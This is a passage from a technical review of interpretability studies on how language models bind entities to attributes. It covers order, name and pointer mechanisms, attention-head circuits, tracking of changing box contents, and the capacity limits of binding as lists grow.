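| Fourth group | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

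The researchers patch the activations at the last token of the second prompt into the last token of the first. What the model answers then depends on what the activations contain:

- **Jam** means the positional mechanism. The patch carried "second group", and the second group in the original prompt contains jam.
- **Ale** means the lexical mechanism. The patch carried "Ann", and in the original prompt Ann loves ale.
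- **Pie** means the reflexive mechanism. The patch carried a pointer to "pie", which the original prompt also contains.
- **Tea** means that the patch had no effect.

The reflexive mechanism seems necessary only when a question gives the attribute and asks for the entity. To work out what Tim loves, the model can store "Tim" at the later token "tea" and search for it there. To work out who loves tea, it can't store "tea" at "Tim" because it processes "Tim" first. It can, however, store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea". When the question mentions tea, the model retrieves the pointer from the earlier "tea" and follows it back to "Tim".

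Because "pie" is also the correct answer to the second prompt, the patch might have copied a finished answer instead of a pointer. To check, the researchers replaced the pie in the second prompt with cod, which the original prompt doesn't mention. A copied answer would make the model say "cod", while a copied pointer to "cod" would match nothing in the original prompt. The model did not say "cod" when they patched the usual layer. It did when they patched one layer later, which shows that it could name a food missing from the prompt. Before that later layer, then, the activations held a pointer and not the answer.

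### Which mechanism decides the answer

The experiments covered nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. The ten tasks covered subjects such as musicians and their instruments, liquids in glasses and entries in Python dictionaries. The experiments tested Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten tasks and the other seven models on two, one about boxes and one about music.

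With 20 groups in the prompt, the positional mechanism determined most answers when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to the middle of the list, it determined only about 20% of answers, and its influence there also depends on the list's length. Many other answers matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the group that the positional mechanism pointed to, which looks more like an imprecise record of position than a fourth mechanism.

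In the middle of the list, the model's use of the other two mechanisms depended on which item in a group it had to name. It used mostly the reflexive mechanism for the first item, mostly the lexical mechanism for the last, and both for items in between, as expected from the one-way flow of attention.

In layers 16 to 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the last token held the information needed for retrieval. To find the layers where the listed items carried each signal, the researchers swapped the items' activations between prompts that differed in only one respect, such as the order of the pairs. Order and name signals affected the answer in layers 12 to 19, and pointers affected it in layers 6 to 12.

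Pointers probably come earlier because the model needs an extra step to fetch them. When the researchers stopped the question's query word in layers 8 to 12 from attending to its earlier copy in the list and the token after that copy, accuracy on questions that rely on pointers fell to 6%. On questions that can use the name, accuracy stayed at 90% even when the query word could not attend to any of the listed items in any layer. The name is already in the question, so the model can look for a match without fetching anything first. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) have since separated the order and name signals inside attention heads.

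These percentages are for prompts where the signals conflict. In a normal prompt they agree, and when Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism point to the same item as one of the others, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave that item. A mechanism may still help the model in ordinary use even if the model's answer usually follows a different mechanism when they conflict.

### What 95% agreement means

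To describe how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a small causal model that adds up their effects. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The score for the item in group i is

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so the positional mechanism also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. Its width σ is a quadratic function of i_P, so the order signal can be sharp at the ends of the list and blurred in the middle. The term 1{i = i_L} equals one for the group that the lexical mechanism points to and zero for the others, and the reflexive term works the same way. The weights w_lex and w_ref can differ from group to group.

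With 20 groups there are 20³ = 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R. For each combination the researchers made 150 patches, converted the language model's scores for the 20 candidate items into probabilities, and averaged them. They fitted the causal model to 70% of these averages and divided the rest equally between validation and testing. To compare a predicted distribution p with a measured one q, they used the Jensen–Shannon similarity:

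1 − ½ Σ_i [p_i log₂(p_i / m_i) + q_i log₂(q_i / m_i)], where m_i = (p_i + q_i) / 2

Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with no overlap score 0. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B on the music task, where each group has three items.

| Causal model | Asked for first item | Asked for middle item | Asked for last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
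| All three, with an exact order signal | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred order signal only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact order signal only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every item | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The 95% is therefore an average similarity between distributions, not the percentage of individual answers that the causal model predicts. It covers only the 20 candidate items, and averaging over 150 patches removes much of the variation between prompts. The baseline is also high, since giving every item the same probability scores 0.5 on average. This uniform prediction would score only about 0.15 if the language model always put all its probability on one item, so the measured distributions must be fairly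 spread out. That is why a prediction that puts all its probability on one group scores lower than the uniform one.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues contrast their full model's score of 0.95 with the 0.44 for an exact order signal, which they treat as the earlier view. Blurring the order signal closes much of that gap, since a blurred signal alone averages about 0.76. The lexical (name) and reflexive (pointer) mechanisms account for the rest. In Qwen2.5-7B, order alone scores between 0.78 and 0.86 on the same task, against 0.92 to 0.94 for the full model, so the other two mechanisms improve the fit by less.

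### The mix depends on the architecture

These nine models all use rotary position embeddings in every layer. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, applied the same experimental design to 22 models, including nine hybrids, which treat position differently from layer to layer. Among the answers that one of the three mechanisms explained, the positional mechanism had the largest share in every model with the same rotary scheme throughout, and the lexical or reflexive mechanism had the largest share in every hybrid. The positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-4.

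Those models also differ in size and training data, so Enouen and Galhotra turned to a set of 665-million-parameter models that differ only in their attention layers. Restricting half the layers to a window of 128 tokens did not reduce the use of order. Removing position embeddings from the other half as well cut the ratio of positional to other retrieval from 0.30 to 0.14. The accuracy of a linear probe for an item's place in the list fell from 94.8% to 82.7%, while that of a probe for the object paired with the item stayed at about 99%. The model seems to rely less on order when it represents order less accurately.

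The change makes the model worse at telling similar keys apart. This fits the explanation, since a model that searches by name will more easily confuse similar names. Enouen and Galhotra had the models find one of four keys, each made of four words. When the keys had two words in common, the model with rotary embeddings throughout found the right one 84.6% of the time, and the hybrid 57.4%.

### Several facts about each entity

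When a list gives one fact per entity, one number is enough to locate each fact. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies short stories with three entities and four relations. A boot might be manufactured in Mexico, designed in Jordan, exported to Turkey and banned in India, and a radio and a chair would each have their own four countries. The paper proposes that the model gives each country two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation, both assigned in order of introduction. Jordan would then be at entity one, relation two, and the twelve countries would form a grid.

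The researchers used partial least squares, a regression that finds the few directions that best predict a set of labels. In layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two to five directions were enough to predict both numbers well, and the activations formed a rough grid when plotted along the top two. Randomly assigned labels served as a control.

They then tested whether the models use the grid. Their question gives one example and asks for the matching fact about someone else, as in "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" If Perm is where Sean lives, the answer is the city where Jose lives. Moving a city's activations across the grid changed its score, which was highest in the cell for its own entity and relation. Shifting the relation number at "Perm" by one lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of the city for the next relation. Shifting the entity number at "Jose"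 had the corresponding effect across entities. Changing the activations in random directions barely affected accuracy.

The relation number is more than a count of mentions and seems to mix order with meaning. When the researchers shuffled the order of facts about the second and third entities, directions learned from the shuffled stories still predicted the original numbers well, and vice versa. Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", also had similar codes.

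The evidence that the grid carries over from one subject to another is weaker. Directions learned from stories about one subject, such as cities, often worked poorly on stories about another, such as jobs, until the researchers added a correction vector. They calculated this vector separately for each cell, so it can itself indicate which cell an item belongs to. For some pairs of subjects, the correction alone predicted the numbers better than the uncorrected activations did.

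The grid fits the three-mechanism account as a two-dimensional version of the positional mechanism. The model computes an entity number and a relation number from the question, then retrieves the item that has both. But Dai and colleagues did not measure how much the model also relies on names or pointers, and their stories have only three entities, few enough for retrieval by order to work well. Measuring that reliance would require pairs of stories in which the entity's number, its name and a pointer to the answer each lead to a different city.

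## Tracing the attention heads that match and fetch

A tag affects the answer only if a later computation uses it, so researchers have looked for the attention heads that compare tags and copy the matching information. They began with lists of fixed facts, then studied stories in which the facts change.

### Working backwards from the answer

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced these heads in Llama-7B. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box Q contains the". The list names the object before the box, so the model can't answer by finding the same words earlier in the text and copying what came next.

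The researchers used path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for everything that comes later. Path patching changes it only on its way to one destination, such as the query of a particular later head. The replacement comes from a prompt with random objects, boxes and question. If p is the probability of the correct answer, each path gets the score

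(p_patched − p_original) / p_original

so a path that halves the probability scores −0.5. The search runs backwards. It starts with the heads that most directly affect the answer, then finds the heads that most affect those, and so on. After removing heads that contributed less than 1%, the researchers had a circuit of 72 heads in four groups. They counted a head once for each token where it matters, so a few heads appear in more than one group.

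| Heads | Token where they act | Number | What they pass on | Full model without them | Circuit without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | Box label in the list | 5 | Unclear | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Position detectors | Box label in the question | 20 | The box's place in the list | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Position transmitters | Last token | 7 | The same place | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Value fetchers | Last token | 40 | The object | 0.19 | 0.00 |

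When the question is about Box Q, the structure readers gather information about that box's clause at the "Q" in the list. The position detectors copy this information to the "Q" in the question, and the position transmitters copy it from there to the last token. There it changes the queries of the value fetchers, which attend to "computer" and copy it into the answer.

To find out what each group passes on, the researchers patched its output between prompts with different boxes and objects. In one pair, the second prompt asked about its third box, which held a computer, and the third box in the first prompt held a cross. Patching output from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer "computer" if the heads carry the object and "cross" if they carry its place. All the value fetchers carried the object, and most of the detectors and transmitters carried the place. None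 of the tests showed what the structure readers carry, so the researchers named them after their attention patterns.

The place seems to be a count of clauses, which would make it an ordering ID. When the second prompt had random text at the start, patching the transmitters gave the predicted answer 35% of the time. An extra clause about another box reduced this to 25%, and mentioning three more boxes just before the relevant clause reduced it to 20%. The signal isn't purely a count, because changing "is in" to "is not in" lowered the rate to 18%.

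The circuit scored 0.66, the same as the full model, when the output of every other head was replaced by its average. Random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero, but this is a weak test because removing most of a model's heads at random would ruin almost any ability. The last two columns of the table show a harder test, in which a group of heads is removed from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit were complete, this would lower both scores equally. Without the value fetchers, the full model still scores 0.19 and the circuit scores zero, so heads outside the circuit must be able to do part of the value fetchers' work. Prakash and colleagues suggest that some of these are backup heads, which become active only when the usual heads are missing. Path patching can easily miss such heads because it changes one path at a time and leaves the usual heads working.

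### What fine-tuning changed

Most of the same circuit works in fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B had extra training on arithmetic, which raised their accuracy on the boxes task to 0.82 even though the training had nothing to do with boxes. With only the 72 heads from Llama-7B's circuit active, they scored 0.73 and 0.72. Vicuna-7B, which had extra training on conversations, scored 0.67 with all its heads active and 0.65 with only those 72.

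To find where the improvement arose, the researchers gave Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model the same prompt and copied the output of one group of heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the value fetchers' output brought Llama-7B up to the fine-tuned model's accuracy, but this would probably happen wherever the improvement arose, because the value fetchers carry the answer itself. The result for the position transmitters is more informative. Copying their output also raised accuracy substantially, which suggests that arithmetic training had made the order signal clearer.

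A new search in Goat-7B found 175 heads, which Prakash and colleagues take as a sign that fine-tuning added components to the circuit. However, that search began with 200 candidates and the Llama-7B search began with 90, so the difference in circuit size may partly reflect the number of candidates. Llama-7B also did better with only those 175 heads active (0.77) than with all its heads (0.66). The additional heads were therefore probably useful before the arithmetic training, and some of the heads outside the set seem to lower its performance.

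### Lookbacks

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers proposed a general account of how a model matches tags. They call the pattern a lookback and describe it in terms borrowed from computer memory. The model copies a piece of information, the source, to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to the payload, the content that the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. These match because both come from the same source, so the head copies the payload to the later token.

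The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and short stories about what people believe. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model answers it with two lookbacks:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for the people and containers hold ordering IDs. Bob is the first person and the bottle the first container, while Carla and the cup are both second.
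2. The model copies these IDs to the drinks. By layers 33 to 38, "coffee" has the address (second person, second container), and next to it the payload "second drink".
3. "Carla" and "cup" in the question receive the same IDs, and by layer 34 the model has copied them to the last token as a pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and attention brings back the payload. The last token now holds "second drink", but not yet the word "coffee".
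5. Between layers 52 and 56, "second drink" acts as a new pointer. It matches the ID at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word itself.

If the question were what Bob believes the cup contains, the pointer would be (first person, second container). No drink has that address, and the prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" when a person has no belief about a container.

The evidence for the fourth step comes from a second story in which Carla and the cup come first and the drinks are new, so the correct answer is, for example, "tea". The researchers patched the last token from this story into the original. Patching after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", so the word had already reached the last token. Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The patch had carried "first drink", which is beer in the original story. If it had carried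 Carla's name, the answer would have stayed "coffee".

Another experiment tested whether the address and pointer are copied from the same source. The researchers swapped the activations at the people and containers. If both copies come from there, they should change together and still match, so the answer should stay the same. It mostly did. When the researchers also froze the activations at the drinks, the addresses kept their old values while the pointer changed, and the model gave the other drink.

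A third lookback seems to handle sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". Patching this sentence alone changed the model's answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question alone changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, only patching both worked, as one would expect if one held the address and the other the pointer. The researchers think this lookback fetches the ordering ID of the person Bob observes, but this is less certain.

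Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In Qwen, it also held for stories with three people, containers and drinks. They chose models already good at the task and analysed only stories the models got right, so their account describes how these models succeed but doesn't explain why others fail. They also tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories. The steps occurred in similar layers, but the IDs occupied different directions. By contrast, Feng and Steinhardt's tags transferred well between most of their tasks, so it is unclear how widely a model reuses one set of directions.

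### Splitting an attention score into order and name

In the lookback account, an attention head matches ordering IDs. But models also retrieve items by name, and the attention score is a single number that doesn't show which kind of match produced it. Lee and colleagues separate the two kinds of match with a method they call contrastive covariance.

The method uses the outer product of a query q and a key k. The researchers average this grid over many pairs in which a feature matches and over many in which it doesn't, keep everything else the same, and subtract:

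ΔC = average of q ⊗ k (match) − average of q ⊗ k (no match)

Suppose queries and keys each have only two numbers. The first is +1 or −1 depending on order, and the second is +1 or −1 depending on the name. The top left entry is always 1 when the orders match and −1 when they differ. The other entries have the same average in both sets and cancel, so ΔC has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0). Only the first coordinate remains, which is where the head compares order.

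In a real head, the features don't line up with coordinates. The researchers therefore apply singular value decomposition, which breaks ΔC into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys. They count the pairs needed to account for 99% of the grid's squared size, which gives the number of dimensions the feature uses. In small attention heads trained on known features, this method gave the right number as long as the features fitted into the head's vectors without overlapping. With too many features, it gave wrong counts.

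Lee and colleagues then applied it to Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, using prompts that list nine objects in nine boxes and ask where one object is. To study order, they always asked about the same object but shuffled the list, and compared the correct box with the others. To study names, they changed only the object the prompt asked about, for example from "jam" to "pen", so the correct box kept its place in the list. In nine heads that often attended to the correct box, order usually took up two or three dimensions and names nine or ten.

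To test these directions, the researchers swapped the order components of the correct box's key and another box's key. This moved some of the attention to the other box. Swapping the name components also moved some of it, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping components along random directions had almost no effect. The heads therefore use both signals, though the experiment measured attention and not the model's answers. In an example that the researchers break down token by token, part of the score comes from neither signal. The method can't identify what produces that part, because it can only find features that have been defined in advance.

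### When two boxes swap contents

When facts change, a model could rewrite its tags as it reads, or it could leave them unchanged and work out the effect of the change when it reaches the question. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (June 2026) tests these possibilities with a single swap. In the prompt, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The items in Box R and Box S are then swapped, and the question is what Box R contains.

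If the model leaves the tags alone, it has to change the one it searches for. Let the boxes have tags 0, 1 and 2. For a swap between boxes i and j, a question about box k should lead to the object with the tag

ρ(k) = j if k = i; i if k = j; k otherwise

Box R has tag 0, the swap turns it into 1, and the object with tag 1 is the sock.

The researchers first patched individual tokens in Gemma2-9B. Information about the sock went straight from its original mention to the end of the prompt, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence. They also patched the full stop after the swap. If the model had already updated all the boxes and stored the result there, this patch should have changed its answers about every box, but it had a clear effect only on the answer about the box in the original question. Patching the colon before the answer had a stronger effect for all three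 boxes, but this is less informative because any method of answering has to bring its result to the last token.

Path patching then produced a circuit much like the one in Llama-7B, with additional heads at the swap sentence. In Gemma2-9B, a circuit of 38 of the 672 heads scored 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model. The circuits for Gemma3-12B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B scored between 0.71 and 0.91. An answer counts as correct if the model ranks the right object above the others in the prompt, so randomly chosen heads score about 0.34 to 0.38. As in the earlier study, the circuits may leave out backup components.

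One group of heads at the last token seems to do the matching. To test this, the researchers estimated the average difference between two tags in the heads' queries and keys, much like a mean intervention. Shifting either the queries or the keys by this difference should move attention to the other box and its object. Shifting both should cancel the effect because the tags match again. The table shows the change in the log ratio of attention to the other pair over attention to the original pair. Positive numbers mean that attention moved as predicted.

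| Model | Random direction | Query shifted | Keys shifted | Both shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | −0.28 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma3-12B | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.10 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

Gemma2-9B fits the prediction well. Gemma3-12B shows the same pattern, but too weakly to add much evidence. In the Llama models, shifting the keys works but shifting the query does not, so nothing cancels when the researchers shift both. They conclude that Llama carries binding information mainly in the keys. But a key can only attract attention if it matches something in the query, so the Llama queries may also contain the tag in a form that an average difference doesn't capture. Lee and colleagues found that queries and keys in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct line up by order, but they intervened only on the keys, so they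 did not test whether shifting the query moves attention.

### Updating while reading or gathering at the question

Tang, Zhao and colleagues addressed the same issue with longer stories in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), published a month earlier. Their prompts have seven boxes and up to twelve operations that put an object into a box, remove it or move it to another box. They trained two kinds of linear probe on the activations at the last token. Global probes predict which box each object is in, while local probes predict only whether an object is in the box the question is about.

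A model that updated a full record as it read could have information about all the boxes at the last token. In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 30% accuracy on objects mentioned in the prompt, with chance at about 12%. The local probes reached almost 90%, with chance at about 50%. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results. Failure at one token doesn't rule out a record spread over many tokens, so the researchers also trained probes at the box labels in each operation. In CodeLlama-13B, those probes found only 29% of the objects in the relevant box, and 13% of the objects they reported were there.

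Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant operations in parallel once the question specifies a box. If the model applied them one at a time, in successive layers at the last token, probes for the box's earlier contents should have worked best in earlier layers, but they didn't.

One weakness is that the models were often wrong in the prompt format used for the probes. CodeLlama-13B gave the exact contents of a box in at most 23% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 26% to 56%, depending on how many operations affected the box. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B reached 57% to 91%. A model might represent the contents of boxes more accurately in a format where it performs better. The analysis of layers avoids part of this problem because it includes only prompts that the model answered correctly.

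The two studies agree that models don't keep an updated record of every box, and the rebinding study cites this as support, but they don't establish the same mechanism. In the longer stories, every operation names its object, so the model can collect the objects mentioned with the right box. A swap names only the boxes, so the model has to go from one box to the other before it can find the object.

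A single swap also can't show whether the model can follow such steps in order. Suppose the prompt swaps R and S and then S and T, so the rabbit ends up in Box T. To answer a question about Box T, the model has to undo the second swap, going from T to S, and then the first, going from S to R. Undoing them in the wrong order leads to the sock. One version of the swap experiments had five boxes and a second swap, but that swap was only a distraction. All the box studies also use objects that are single tokens. Longer names could be harder to trace, as Feng and Steinhardt found when their attributes were whole sentences.

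### Adding and removing objects

Tang and colleagues found four groups of heads in CodeLlama-13B that handle putting an object into a box, with much the same roles as in the 2024 circuit. They compared these heads with the ones that retrieve an object from the opening list. The two circuits used mostly different heads to gather information at the box labels, but both passed order information to the last token in the same directions.

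Removal, by contrast, bypasses binding. The model seems to mark a removed object with a tag that lowers the object's score relative to the others, whichever box the question is about. When the researchers erased the tag at the object's token, the model named the object again. Erasing it at the box label did not have this effect, even though a probe could read the tag there too.

In the original stories this shortcut always gives the right result, because each object exists in only one box. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote stories in which it should fail:

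| Story | CodeLlama-13B wrongly omits the object | Llama-3.1-70B wrongly omits the object |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the prompt removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each hold a pill, and the prompt removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The prompt removes a peach and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag in a single layer brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two stories. For the peach, it worked in only 24% of CodeLlama-13B's failures and 50% of the larger model's. The researchers think this is because the model also has to work out that the peach went into the new box after being removed.

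## Measuring how binding fails as entities are added

The tags that Feng and Steinhardt invented failed when they were too close together. If a model's own tags fail the same way, binding should get worse as lists grow. Researchers have since tested this prediction.

### Separating the number of pairs from the length of the text

Adding pairs to a prompt also makes it longer and moves the early pairs further from the question. An experiment therefore has to vary the number of pairs, the position of the queried pair and the amount of filler text separately. It also has to record which wrong answers the model gives. Suppose a model is given a list of twenty people and their cities, and answers half the questions correctly. If most of its errors name the next person's city, it can locate the right pair approximately. If the errors are spread evenly over the list, it may only be picking a city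 that the text mentioned.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, varied the number of pairs K and the amount of filler. Their prompts assign tasks to K entities, add a block of unrelated text and ask for one entity's task. The model chooses from a pool of 25 tasks, so random guessing is right b = 4% of the time. They rescale the recall p so that a single pair scores 1 and chance scores 0:

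r(K) = (p(K) − b) / (p(1) − b)

Capacity is the smallest number of pairs at which r falls below one half. Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, capacity ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the maximum in the test.

The low end of that range is close to no binding at all. A model that remembered the listed tasks but not who had which would be right half the time with two pairs, already below the halfway mark of about 0.52, and a third of the time with three. The older models in the study had a median capacity of 3, which is barely better.

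The measured effect of filler also depends on the baseline. With eight pairs, recall in eight of the models was between 27% and 96% without filler, and between 10% and 31% after 256 tokens of it. Filler roughly halved capacity when capacity was measured against single-pair recall without filler, but hardly changed it when the baseline was single-pair recall after the same filler. This is because filler makes even one pair harder to recall, and the second baseline already includes that loss.

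Ravulapalli and Chadha's lists still get longer as K increases, so their capacity figures partly reflect length. Gur-Arieh and colleagues controlled for this by padding lists of 3 to 19 groups to the length of a 20-group list. The results stayed close to those without padding, which suggests that the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens.

### The middle of a long list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested every list length from 3 to 20 groups in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The positional mechanism worked well for the first and last groups at every length, but it gradually lost influence over the groups in between as the list grew, which led to the weakness they found in the middle of 20-group lists. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeated the test in Gemma-2-2B with ten groups and found that the positional mechanism predicted the model's answers well for the first three groups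 and the last one, but not for the six in between.

The order signal is already blurred in the activations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained linear probes to read a group's position in lists of 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups. The probes easily identified the first and last groups, but the middle groups overlapped, and overlapped more in longer lists.

The lexical (name) and reflexive (pointer) mechanisms compensate for much of this. The name had more effect, and order had less, when the two pointed to nearby groups. To test the model without this help, the researchers patched in a name or pointer that matched nothing in the prompt. The model then relied on order alone, and its answers scattered around the place that order pointed to.

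The amount of blurring can also depend on the prompt. Tang and colleagues found that removing an object from one box affected the model's scores for other boxes in a way that seemed to depend on their place in the list. They saw much less of this when the prompt included two worked examples.

To approximate ordinary text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time. In Gemma-2-2B, the mix of mechanisms stayed much the same even when the prompt was ten times longer. With still more filler, the name signal weakened, and order determined slightly more of the answers while becoming less precise. At 10,000 tokens, the order signal had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group, but remained stronger in the second half. The researchers suggest this could help explain why models often miss information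 in the middle of long documents. Real documents may be harder, because the filler was deliberately free of anything to track.

### An illustration with evenly spaced tags

A simple calculation shows how crowding could produce some of these errors. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any model. Suppose that n tags are evenly spaced along a line of fixed length L, so that the distance between neighbours is

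d = L / (n − 1)

The network reads a tag with some random error and picks the nearest tag on the line. The error follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ everywhere. A tag at the end of the line has one neighbour, so only an error of more than d/2 in that direction causes a mistake. A tag in the middle has neighbours on both sides, so an error in either direction can cause one:

P(mistake at an end) = Q(d / 2σ)

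P(mistake in the middle) = 2 Q(d / 2σ)

Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. For a line of length 12σ, the results are:

| Number of tags | Spacing | Mistakes at an end | Mistakes in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.00σ | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 3.00σ | 7% | 13% |
| 10 | 1.33σ | 25% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.63σ | 38% | 75% |

On a longer line, the mistakes would begin at a higher n, but tags in the middle would still have twice the error rate of tags at the ends. In most mistakes, the network picks a tag close to the correct one. With 20 tags, it mistakes a middle tag for one of its two immediate neighbours 41% of the time.

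Like the measured order signal, the illustration gets worse as the list grows, is worst in the middle, and has errors that cluster around the right place. But its constant noise makes the ends too unreliable. With 20 tags, its error rate at the ends is 38%, whereas the measured order signal is still sharp there. Evenly spaced tags also make the second item as hard as the tenth and make both ends equally reliable, but in the ten-group test, three groups were reliable at the start and only one at the end.

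The illustration also leaves out names and pointers, which may be why it predicts ordinary errors poorly. Ravulapalli and Chadha examined the wrong answers seven models gave without patching. The models named a neighbouring pair's task no more often than chance. Recall was best for early pairs and did not recover at the end of the list. The 256 tokens of filler before the question may have removed an advantage for the last pairs, but the researchers did not test this. The near misses that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found came from patched prompts in which the signals conflicted, so they are better evidence about the order signal than about a model's everyday mistakes.

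### Missing information or failed retrieval

A wrong answer could mean that the model never stored the pair, or that it stored the pair and failed to retrieve it. Ravulapalli and Chadha show why recall alone can't distinguish these. Let s be the probability that the model has stored the pair and a the probability that it retrieves a stored pair. If it guesses whenever either step fails, its recall is

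p = b + (1 − b) s a

With b = 0.04, a recall of 0.52 means that s times a is 0.5. The model might store half the pairs and retrieve all of them, or store every pair and retrieve half.

Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, looked inside models to separate the two, using the N-back task from psychology. In this task, the model must say whether each letter in a sequence matches the letter N places earlier. This requires matching letters to places, which is related to, but not the same as, binding attributes to entities. Every sequence had 24 letters, so raising N did not lengthen the text.

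Gong tested 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. Median sensitivity, a measure of how well a model's responses separate matches from non-matches, fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4. At N = 2, the models wrongly reported a match for 79% of letters that had appeared one place too early or too late, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

The models had the information needed to avoid these errors. Given one true match and one near match, a linear probe almost always identified the true match at N = 2, while the models' own preferences were correct only 63% of the time. Sharpening the attention of the most important heads raised sensitivity by a median of at most 0.05, whereas removing half of the information about which letters stood at the other earlier places raised it by 0.60. The second intervention requires knowing the right place in advance, so a model couldn't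 use it as a remedy, but its effect suggests that interference from other letters causes many of the errors.

Gong concludes that the limit lies in reading items out. That conclusion doesn't directly apply to long lists, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues had trouble reading the middle positions with probes. Some of the order information in those lists seems to be missing or at least hard to read, though the model can still find the answer by name.

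Repeatedly changing the same facts strains a model differently from adding entities. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), model size explained 49% of the variation in how well models recalled old associations after learning new ones, but only 6% of the variation in how well they recalled new associations despite the old ones. Context window size predicted neither. In the hardest tests of new associations, accuracy was usually either above 85% or below 5%, so an average would have been close to almost none of the results.

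### More objects in one picture

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, also make more binding errors as objects are added. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, whether a picture contained a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number rose towards 50. When the target had a unique colour, accuracy was perfect with any number of objects, so the difficulty came from having to combine colour and shape, not from the number of objects alone.

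The same researchers had the models describe scenes of 10 to 15 flat shapes. Errors increased with the number of "feature triplets", sets of three objects such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, which could lead a model to report a yellow X. Counting also became much less accurate from six objects onwards, but this is weaker evidence about binding because a model can count objects without knowing which colour goes with which shape, as long as it can tell them apart.

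Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, changed how many features the objects shared while keeping their number fixed. Qwen2-VL-7B had to name the one object that a caption left out:

| Objects in the picture | Few shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

When objects shared more features, the model represented the missing object's location less clearly. The last column shows the results after the researchers replaced the activations at the last token with their average over easier pictures with the missing object in the same location. This recovered about half the loss, so the less clear representation of location explains part of it. The drop between 9 and 16 objects is harder to interpret because the larger pictures used only nine colours and nine shapes,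 so even the easier ones contained objects that shared features.

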